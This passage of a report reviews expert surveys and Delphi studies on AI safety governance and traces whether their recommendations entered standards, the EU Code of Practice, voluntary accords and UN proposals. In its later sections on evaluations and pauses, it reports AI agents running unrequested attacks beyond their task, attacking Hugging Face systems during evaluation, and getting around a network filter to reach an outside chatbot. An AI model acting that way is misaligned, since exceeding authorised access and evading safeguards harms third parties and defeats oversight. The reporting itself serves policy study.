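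Sackman's other main complaint was that panelists put too little effort into their answers. He timed himself as a member of a Delphi panel and averaged 19 seconds on each of 207 questions. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in his answers. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues spent about as little time on each statement, so this complaint also applies to one-time surveys.

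He concluded that organisations should stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. He had looked at about 150 studies, but wrote that he was suggesting, without proof, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

The experiments on accuracy rebut part of the critique. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the median, the answers would bunch together but the median would stay where it was. When a panel's median gets closer to the truth, some people must have changed their answers for a better reason than conformity. The argument is weaker for studies that report a mean, which can improve just because the most extreme answers move closer to the rest.

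A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright separates the two influences more directly. One group made its forecasts again without feedback, a second saw the group's averages, and a third read the other members' reasons but not the averages. People who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be improvements, and their accuracy rose most. The other groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to bring them closer to the truth. Sackman's criticism therefore seems right for feedback that consists only of a median, but too sweeping for feedback that includes arguments.

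Sherif's experiment also differs from a good Delphi study because nobody in the dark room knew anything useful that the others did not. In one of the studies that found no gain from Delphi, the panelists likewise all had the same information. AI safety studies may have this problem too, because their panels often come from a small field in which people have read the same papers.

Saeri and colleagues gave their panel both ratings and reasons, which is the better design, but they don't report which had more influence. The main reply to Sackman depends on panels moving towards a correct answer, so it can't be used for items about value.

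### The record of AI experts as forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts on those threats or superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

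| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But all four outcomes come from one fast-moving subject, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

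The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A reader therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than experts predict.

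The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, a large gain. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median didn't beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well.

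Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November and December 2025, it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

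One commenter objected that the set had only 15 problems. Solving 14% of them means solving about two, and 33% means five. The commenter added that earlier models had together solved three, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was still far too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about AI in general.

A later result supports the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026, when the longest length at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the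 survey closed. Most of the expected increase had already happened by then, though the forecast could still turn out close if progress stalled.

A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted AI benchmark scores and revenues for the end of 2025, and found that the benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and the revenue forecasts much too low.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies predict. Given the panel's record, this gap is poor evidence that the companies are wrong. Nor does it show that they are right, because a forecaster can underestimate how well AI will do on a programming test and still be correct that superintelligence is far away. The panel's median also omits the spread of the forecasts, about half of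 which comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### From forecasts to conditions

When experts underestimate AI progress, they mainly get the timing of safety conditions wrong. An expert who expects a capability in 2030 may think a safeguard against it can wait, and if the capability arrives in 2026, the safeguard will be late. One remedy is to tie conditions to test results instead of dates. "Isolate any model that can break into a network unaided" remains good advice whether the first such model appears next year or in ten years. This doesn't help with treaties and agencies, which governments have to start work on long before anyone has a test result.

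The tournament's climate forecasts may be a better guide than its AI forecasts to how well experts predict the growth of safety institutions, because an international inspectorate, like a hydrogen industry, needs investment, construction and political support. If experts overestimate how fast people build things and underestimate how fast models improve, safeguards will be further behind AI than either error alone suggests. This is a guess from one tournament, but it would be easy to test by asking expert panels when they expect specific institutional steps to happen.

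A good forecasting record also doesn't show whose opinion on long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so listening only to the most accurate forecasters probably wouldn't settle the dispute.

Rowe and Wright cite earlier research suggesting that expertise helps more in judging the present state of a field than in predicting change. Researchers told O'Brien and colleagues that tests for dangerous capabilities needed work. If the earlier research is right, that judgment deserves more weight than a panel's predicted date for AGI.

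### Wording and agreement bias

Small changes to a question can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked them when full automation would arrive, describing it in terms of either tasks or occupations. The median dates for the two descriptions were 69 years apart, according to a discussion of the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

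If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so respondents should give about the same date for both. A researcher from the Institute replied that the two dates may reasonably differ. For example, someone might think a machine could do everything a judge does without being able to replace a judge. But that would hardly explain a gap of seven decades. More likely, many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them picture.

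The answer format also affects experts' estimates. The post describes a 2023 survey in which the Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The Institute's researcher regards this as a difficulty specific to measuring very small probabilities. Saeri and colleagues had their panel divide 100 points among five levels of harm, which makes a chance of 1 in 15 million practically impossible to express. This is a reason for caution about their finding that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

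The post mainly criticized a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030. Even the slowest scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so the critic thought the question would push expectations upwards. The researcher replied that people who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some panelists thought it had already come true.

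The second error was in how the Institute reported the results. The survey question was what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the Institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. This was wrong because two people could both answer 23% even if one was almost certain of that share and the other was only half sure. The Institute corrected the text after critics pointed this out.

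Abstract wording tends to raise agreement. In a 1940 survey that Rowe and Wright describe, 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it to the extent of letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. Most of the practices in Schuett and colleagues' survey are also worded abstractly, so they might have drawn more agreement than a specific statement would, such as one that auditors may stop a release for three months.

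Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose an expert somewhat supports outside audits (1 on a scale from −2 to 2) and somewhat opposes notifying rival companies (−1), but habitually answers one point too high. The recorded ratings are 2 and 0, so the expert seems to strongly support audits and to be neutral on notification.

Schuett and colleagues found disagreement in only 4.5% of ratings, and none for seven of the 50 statements. Nearly all the statements favoured more precautions, so experts who wanted precautions and experts who tend to agree with any statement would have given the same answers. The researchers could have tested for this by giving half the panel the opposite statements. If, for example, 98% of one half agreed that labs should commission audits, and 40% of the other half agreed that labs may reasonably release a model without one,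 some of the agreement would have come from how the statements were worded.

Forced ranking removes this bias, because adding a point to every item leaves their order unchanged. The expert above would still rank audits ahead of notification. A trade-off question works similarly by asking what an expert would give up for a measure, such as how many weeks of delay an audit would be worth. Uuk and colleagues partly forced such choices by limiting experts to ten measures. But a ranking can't show whether the top item is worth doing or the bottom one is harmful. Researchers could fix this by asking each expert to mark the point in the ranking below which they would rather do nothing.

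### Who gets asked

Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and also considered who was available and willing to take part. Of the 92 people they invited, 55% answered, which is a high rate for surveys of AI researchers. Non-response can't overturn their main result, because even if all 41 people who did not answer had opposed risk assessments, 50 of the 92 would still have supported them. The choice of the 92 matters more, because someone who thinks AGI is a distraction from present harms, and has therefore never published on AGI safety, had little chance of an invitation.

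Recruitment through personal networks has a similar effect. The Millennium Project recruited through local groups and contacts that are likely to share its interest in global governance. A different recruiter might have found more critics of the United Nations, but nobody can tell how many more.

There is less evidence on how gender and region affect the answers. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women, but their sample was small. The Millennium Project and Saeri and colleagues had too few participants from Africa to show how experts there would answer as a group.

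Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some members of their panel may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that anonymity and averaging limit the influence of any one person's interests. Averaging partly cancels out interests that differ, but not interests that the experts share. If everyone who works on AI risk benefits when governments take the subject seriously, an average of many answers will contain the same bias as a single answer, and anonymity stops readers from checking for it.

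Who is on a panel can determine whether any view has a majority. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups about the effects of AI in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
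| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts and superforecasters are mostly optimistic about AI's overall impact, and the public is not. But on how AI will affect relationships, experts agree with the public, not the superforecasters, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the optimism.

In the 2022 tournament, an educated public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which counts against Sackman's claim that experts and laypeople often give indistinguishable answers. However, whether an impact is positive is partly a question of value, and forecasting hydrogen prices accurately does not give anyone extra authority on questions of value. A study that asks what society should require of AI developers could put its factual items to experts and its value items to both experts and the public, and report where the two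 groups differ.

### Conditions that nobody can yet meet

Experts can agree on a condition without knowing how to fulfil it. In the Millennium Project's Delphi study, half of the participants who rated the item gave a 9 or 10 to requiring "proof of alignment" with agreed international principles, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD. The project recommended that developers prove both alignment and safety, which was a separate item, before the UN certifies a national licence.

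Several participants doubted that such a proof was possible. One could not see what would count as proof. Another observed that international bodies negotiate their values between equal states, and asked how a machine could align itself with such values. A third argued that outsiders can judge a mind only by what it does, so software that audits an AGI's internal states might make no sense.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. A proof needs a precise statement of the claim. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never write to a certain file, because both the program and the file are exactly defined. Nobody has defined "respects human dignity" that exactly. The proof would also have to cover every version of itself that an AGI produces by rewriting its code.

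Enforcing this condition strictly would amount to a ban, because no developer would get a licence. If the regulator instead accepted whatever developers could produce, "proof" would come to mean extensive test results. A participant who wanted a ban and one who wanted thorough testing could both have rated the item 10, so the 50% figure doesn't clearly support either policy.

Proof of alignment is the clearest case, but another is auditing an AGI's training material for bias before licensing. Forty-nine percent gave this a 9 or 10. One participant replied that the material may contain trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from, and that checking it all would be nearly impossible.

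Romanosky and colleagues had their panel judge feasibility as well as desirability, which helps. Researchers could go further and ask panelists whether any method for meeting the condition exists today and, if not, in what year they expect one. Researchers could later check the predicted year against what happened to help judge the panel's reliability.

### Describing opinion and certifying truth

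Researchers who run these studies often defend them by making modest claims about what they show. Schuett and colleagues wanted to learn which practices already had broad support and which needed more work. Saeri and colleagues present their probabilities as a summary of what experts believe. Khodyakov (2023) says the goal of Delphi is to explore whether a consensus exists, though he adds that people often use the result in place of missing evidence. Even Sackman allowed that the method might have some value as an informal aid to thinking.

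A survey can report expert opinion correctly even when the experts are wrong. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute correctly reported that the median expert expected 14% on a programming test, although that forecast was wrong. This is a good answer to complaints about accuracy, but not to complaints about wording and selection. A description of expert opinion is itself wrong if an equally fair question would have produced a different result, or if the survey didn't invite the people who disagree.

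The percentage of experts who rate a measure highly is not enough to justify making it a rule. A minister who requires proof of alignment because half a panel rated it highly is treating the panel's opinion as evidence that developers can supply the proof. The participants' written reasons are safer to use because a minister can check them directly. For example, a minister can check the objection that nobody has defined such a proof without knowing how many panellists agreed with it.

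## Have standards bodies, companies and lawmakers adopted the recommendations?

Companies, officials and standards bodies have at least partly adopted several of the measures that experts endorsed in 2023. It is much harder to show that the expert studies led them to do so.

Schuett and colleagues set out how they thought a survey like theirs could be useful. In their simple model, a safety practice becomes law in four steps:

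1. Different companies experiment with ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Standards bodies draw on the best practices.
4. Lawmakers turn the standards into law.

Third-party model audits are an example of how a recommendation might become a legal requirement. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test it for risky behaviour. A survey in which 98% of experts favour such audits is evidence of wider support for the practice. A standard could then specify how much access an auditor gets, and a law could require developers to meet the standard.

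The survey was mainly meant to help with the second step. Schuett and colleagues add that the steps often happen in parallel. In Europe the order was partly reversed, since the European Union (EU) passed its AI Act in 2024 with duties stated in general terms, and experts worked out the details afterwards.

### Three tests of influence

A measure may appear in a law because of a study, or because the people drafting the law already favoured it. Three tests help tell these cases apart: whether the drafters cite the study, whether its authors sat on the drafting body, and whether the measure had an earlier source.

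Whether a law or technical standard cites a survey is weak evidence of whether the survey influenced it. Drafters can cite a survey to support something they had already decided. They could also use a survey without citing it, since laws and standards refer mostly to other laws and standards.

An author on the drafting body could have used the study's results there. But people who run a survey on audits usually have opinions about audits already, and would have brought them to the drafting even without the study.

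The third test is the most convincing, but the survey by Schuett and colleagues could hardly ever pass it because nearly all its statements came from existing practices or proposals. The survey could still have helped a measure become law by showing how widely experts supported it, but the law would look the same whether or not the survey had helped.

The Millennium Project's influence is also hard to establish. Its panel gave some of its highest ratings to an off-switch, a rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI, and a ban on subliminal manipulation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had already required a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and banned some harmful subliminal techniques. Glenn published his list two years later, in a paper for the Commission,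 so the draft law may have influenced the study rather than the reverse. His off-switch condition goes further than the proposal because the AGI must be unable to disable the switch. A law with that detail would be better evidence of influence, though AI researchers had discussed the problem for years.

### IEEE 2863 and how a standard is made

IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes a standard called IEEE 2863 on how organisations should govern their use and development of AI. Glenn was a voting member of the group that wrote it, so the second test is easy to apply.

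An IEEE standard starts with a request that states the proposed scope, purpose and need. IEEE authorised the 2863 project on 13 February 2020. A working group then writes a draft, which takes six months to more than three years, according to IEEE's process overview (2022). The ballot takes another six months to a year or more. A review committee then checks the result and submits it to the standards board. The board approved IEEE 2863 on 4 June 2026.

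A draft needs at least 75% of the votes in favour to pass the ballot. People who expressed an interest can vote even if they took no part in the drafting. IEEE (2023) also requires the group to consider every negative vote that comes with comments, even after the draft has reached 75%.

IEEE voters accept or reject a whole document, like the signatories of a joint statement. Unlike most of the drafting meetings on AI safety, IEEE has a rule that the group must consider objections, though it can still overrule them.

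The project took more than six years. IEEE authorises projects for four years, so it must have extended this one at least once before October 2025, when its New Standards Committee recommended another extension to the end of 2026 (IEEE, 2025). Glenn, a member of the group, wrote in early 2023 that IEEE would release the standard in a few months, but the release came about three years later than he predicted. The project began before OpenAI released GPT-3, so the technology changed almost completely while the group was writing its advice.

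IEEE 2863 is a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full standard. According to IEEE's *P7003 Draft Minutes* (2019), from a group working on a different AI standard, a recommended practice uses "should" and "may" where a standard uses "must" and "shall". Even a full standard binds only those who declare that they follow it, according to the same minutes.

The same minutes report that another group started writing a full standard but found it was recommending things nobody had done yet, so there was no best practice to write down. It settled for a recommended practice, which a later group could upgrade once people had experience. This problem is extreme for AGI conditions, because nobody can have experience governing a system that hasn't been built. In the four-step model, the third step depends on material from the first two.

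Glenn complained in 2023 that the standards from IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered only narrow AI. The final IEEE standard still seems to. IEEE (2026) describes it as a set of principles and processes for an organisation's governing body, with case studies of "specific artificial intelligence applications" that are partly meant to show how to resolve conflicts between principles. The description doesn't mention AGI or any of Glenn's conditions. Because the advice is general enough for both a company trying to build AGI and a bank that uses AI to assess loans, it is unlikely to include a protected off-switch.

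The scope also changed. IEEE's original project description listed safety among the criteria and included performance auditing. The final description mentions neither, though the document may still cover both. Checking the individual clauses means buying the text of IEEE (2026), which one seller has offered since September for $102 before tax.

IEEE 2863 therefore passes the second test, but there is no sign that it includes Glenn's ideas on AGI. He had one vote in a group whose project scope IEEE had set three years before he published his list, so a seat on a drafting body is weaker evidence of adoption than it first appears.

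### ISO, NIST and the European standards bodies

Schuett and colleagues hoped their results would help adapt two documents to general-purpose AI: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risks. Both predate the survey, so nothing in their original versions came from it.

The survey suggests that many safety experts knew little about such documents. A quarter of respondents could not judge the statement on company-wide risk management, which gave the NIST framework and a general ISO standard as examples. The researchers suspect that many of these respondents had never heard of either, which would make them unlikely to influence such standards.

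ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, a few months after the survey. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its procedures for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and checking its own work. An outside certifier can confirm that the organisation meets them. The standard requires risk assessments and internal audits, both of which the survey's respondents supported. But ISO had long required both in its information security management standard, so ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't meet the third test either.

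A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the third-party model audit that experts ranked near the top, because the certifier examines how a company is managed. A company with excellent procedures and a valid certificate could still release a model that can help someone grow a pathogen.

NIST came closer to adopting the recommendations in July 2024, when it published a supplement on generative AI that focuses particularly on testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. The supplement is voluntary, and developers and researchers were already calling for both practices before 2023.

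Schuett and colleagues also addressed CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that were preparing harmonised standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law, so these standards come closest in practice to the model's fourth step. The researchers wanted the risk management standard to include risk assessments before training, tests for dangerous capabilities, and a pause if the tests find them. They also wanted an internal audit team, a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, none of which the relevant article of the draft Act explicitly mentioned.

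In the final Act, that article covers high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so it turned out to be the wrong place for most of these measures. Legislators set separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives the details.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

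The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until a year later. There has been little time to see how strictly the Commission will treat a company that signs the Code and then does not follow it.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones. It contains several of the practices from the 2023 survey, including outside evaluation. In the first draft, the drafters asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for external audits of this kind, so the draft went beyond the law.

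The final version kept the requirement, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent evaluators must assess the model unless it is already proven to be comparably safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception saves effort when a developer releases a small update. It could also exempt a model because it resembles an older one, even if a small change in training has given it a new ability. The second makes sense while there are few qualified evaluators, but a company that wants to avoid external assessment has little reason to search hard for them.

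The Code is much more specific than the surveys about what evaluators need. Under the Code, they should get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity and its written reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safety measures. If a filter blocks every answer about pathogens, an evaluator who sees only the filtered version can't find out what the model could answer without the filter, or what a user could extract by getting around it. In practice, outside evaluators have often had limited access, which makes their tests less rigorous.

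Each survey has a co-author who was a vice-chair of a working group on the Code, so both surveys may have influenced it. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 survey, was a vice-chair of the fourth group and is named on the title page of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, as a vice-chair of the first group. But that group dealt with transparency and copyright, and a footnote in the survey describes the paper as "entirely unrelated" to his work on the Code.

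Yoshua Bengio chaired the third working group and helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, shortly before the first draft came out, participants in the dialogues had asked for independent audits. Two surveys and a series of meetings thus have people in common with the drafting team. This overlap shows how small the field is, but it doesn't establish which of the surveys or meetings, if any, made a difference.

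Uuk and colleagues wrote their survey with the Code in mind, but the dates also count against its influence. Their paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the Commission published the first draft, which already included external testing. The drafters may have seen the results earlier, or used them later to defend the measure. But external testing predates both surveys, as the tests of GPT-4 show, so this survey also fails the third test.

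The Code has since become a source for company policies. The testing organisation METR wrote a model policy for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, and secondarily on elements common to companies' existing policies and on SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. A developer that adopts the template will be following a code that partly describes what other developers were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide, in which case the Code will have more influence than its number of signatories suggests.

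### Three measures in October 2026

The table tracks three measures that experts supported. For each measure, the 2024 figures are the lowest and highest shares of experts who agreed it would be effective, across four areas of risk.

| Measure | Support in 2023 | Thought effective in 2024 | Status in October 2026 | Evidence that the studies had influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 98% agreed | 62–87% | In the EU Code, with exceptions; in a voluntary White House accord | Weak: a survey author helped lead work on the Code, but the idea was older |
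| Evaluations before release | 98% agreed | 70–86% for risk assessments | An EU duty for the most capable models; common at large developers | Weak: labs were already doing them |
| Pausing when safeguards are lacking | Mean of 1.6 out of 2 | 51–78% for halts at limits set by a third party | Anthropic has weakened its promise; OpenAI has paused several times | None: companies pointed to incidents and test results |

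### Audits by promise

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the internal audit team, third-party audits and board risk committee in the 2023 survey. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no lab with an internal audit team or a board risk committee, and only OpenAI, of the three leading labs, had announced plans for third-party model audits.

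This is progress, but it is poor evidence that the survey had any effect. Large banks have long had internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, so anyone who wanted AI companies to look well governed could have copied these measures from banks.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it has no legal force. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings assume the law requires a measure, companies carry it out well and competent regulators oversee it. The 62 to 87% of experts who thought audits would be effective were therefore rating something very different from the accord, and their ratings can't be cited in its favour.

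The accord fits the view of the RAND panel, which placed more hope in voluntary standards than in compulsory audits. The accord's main weakness, shared by all voluntary promises, is that the companies can abandon it when it becomes expensive.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

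An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal testing, stages that an audit shortly before release would miss. The idea is closer to Glenn's continuous audit than to the model audit in the 2023 survey, though there is no sign that Amodei got it from him. But evaluators who spend every day in a company may become reluctant to criticise it. Their independence will depend largely on who chooses them, who can remove them and whether they can publish unfavourable findings without permission.

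### Evaluations that arrive before a release

By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on tests for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by having testers attack them. Of the three measures, testing has gone furthest towards the model's fourth step. The main question now is what developers do with the results.

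In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the testers switched off OpenAI's filters for cyber requests and gave the model tasks in a simulated network. In 29.2% of runs it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

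The Code calls for this kind of access, and the testers found something that a test of the filtered product might have missed. The result became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known the result earlier and judged its filters good enough. But customers and governments without access to the test had to decide whether to use the model before they could see the result.

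A different evaluation apparently did stop a release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI ran these tests itself, which is a point in favour of internal testing, although outsiders can't tell how often a company has seen a similar result and released the model anyway.

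### Promises to pause and actual pauses

Before 2026, companies had made fairly strong promises to stop if they could not make a model safe. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The EU Code has a similar rule. Each signatory adopts a framework meant to ensure that its models' systemic risks are "acceptable" (as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu). The company defines what counts as acceptable and goes ahead only if it judges that the risks meet that definition.

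Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. After the change, made in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The 2023 survey can't settle whether a company should pause alone, because its statement was that "AGI labs" should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Some respondents may have imagined all the labs stopping together, and others a single lab stopping while its rivals carried on. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so if all of them adopted the new policy, none would pause,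 even though a race is most dangerous in those conditions.

A few months later OpenAI paused work several times. In July its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that got around a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

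Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had given up the general promise six months earlier. A written commitment is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will pause, but outsiders can hold the company to it, which they can't do with a decision made at the time.

These pauses differ from what experts supported in two ways. First, respondents in 2023 wanted a lab to stop when it detects a dangerous capability, ideally before the capability does any damage. OpenAI restricted some internal work on Astra in August because it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability, but its larger pauses came after agents had already exceeded their limits. Second, Uuk and colleagues asked about red lines set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt, whereas OpenAI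 decided for itself when to stop, what to stop and when it would be safe to restart.

Schuett and colleagues' model does not include accidents as a step. In the summer of 2026, accidents led within weeks to what the survey had recommended three years earlier, although no standard or law required it.

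## What became of the proposals at the United Nations?

Glenn took his proposals to the United Nations (UN) because no company or national parliament can create a global treaty on AGI or an agency to enforce it. He first made a submission to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. He then chaired an expert panel that published five proposals in May 2025. The UN has since created two bodies on AI, but neither deals specifically with AGI, and the five proposals do not seem to have moved past discussion.

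The Compact led to international work on AI, but not to the focus on AGI that Glenn wanted. The terms of reference for his later panel list the Compact among several efforts that had dealt more with narrower kinds of AI.

### A panel for the Council of Presidents

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, elects a new president every year. Former presidents make up the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. They know many diplomats and can often get their views heard, but the Council has no vote in the Assembly and does not speak for the UN.

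The Council asked for the panel in its Seoul Declaration of 2024, according to the annex of the Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, the Dutch edition of the panel's report. The Council wanted AGI experts to draw up a framework and guidelines for the Assembly to consider. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists eight members besides Glenn, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue of China.

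At least three of the panel's eight members also took part in the Millennium Project's study. Russell and Jaan Tallinn were among the 55 experts in the first phase, and Mariana Todorova co-wrote the scenarios. The panel gave the study's ideas a route to the UN, but it was not an independent check on them.

On 28 May 2025, the project announced that the panel had submitted its report to the Assembly's president. The warning about AGI came from a panel working for former officials, though some press reports attributed it to "the UN". The Assembly's president can receive a report without anyone at the UN endorsing it. By that November, there had been briefings at UN side events, a dinner with the Assembly's president and editions in nine languages. The report had evidently drawn some attention from diplomats, but the Assembly had not voted on it.

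### The five proposals

All the panel's members believed that AGI might well arrive within this decade. They expected national and international governance to take years to set up, so they wanted the Assembly to start at once. They proposed:

- a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, to discuss the other four proposals
- a global observatory to track research relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings
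- an international system to identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most of the details to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. The panel wanted this one to define levels of risk and match each to an international response, ranging from common standards and licences to joint research centres for the riskiest AGI. The convention would also set red lines or tripwires for development. Governments could sign such a treaty before agreeing where to draw the red lines, which makes it easier to conclude but postpones the hardest negotiations.

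The panel's proposals omit the governance model rated highest in the Millennium Project's Delphi study (51%), a multi-stakeholder body working with narrow AI systems. They include a UN AGI agency, the core of the second-highest-rated model (47%), only as a subject for study.

There are good reasons for both choices. The two models were only five favourable ratings apart, so the ranking was a weak reason to prefer either. The leading model depends on narrow AI systems that can supervise AGI, and the Assembly can't create those by voting. It can order a study, which also commits governments to much less than an agency would. The study could examine many Delphi participants' doubts about whether the UN can enforce anything.

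The panel mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a suggested model for the agency, but considers AGI much more complex to govern. The Delphi participants were even less enthusiastic about this model, and rated learning from the verification of weapons treaties lowest of all 41 items.

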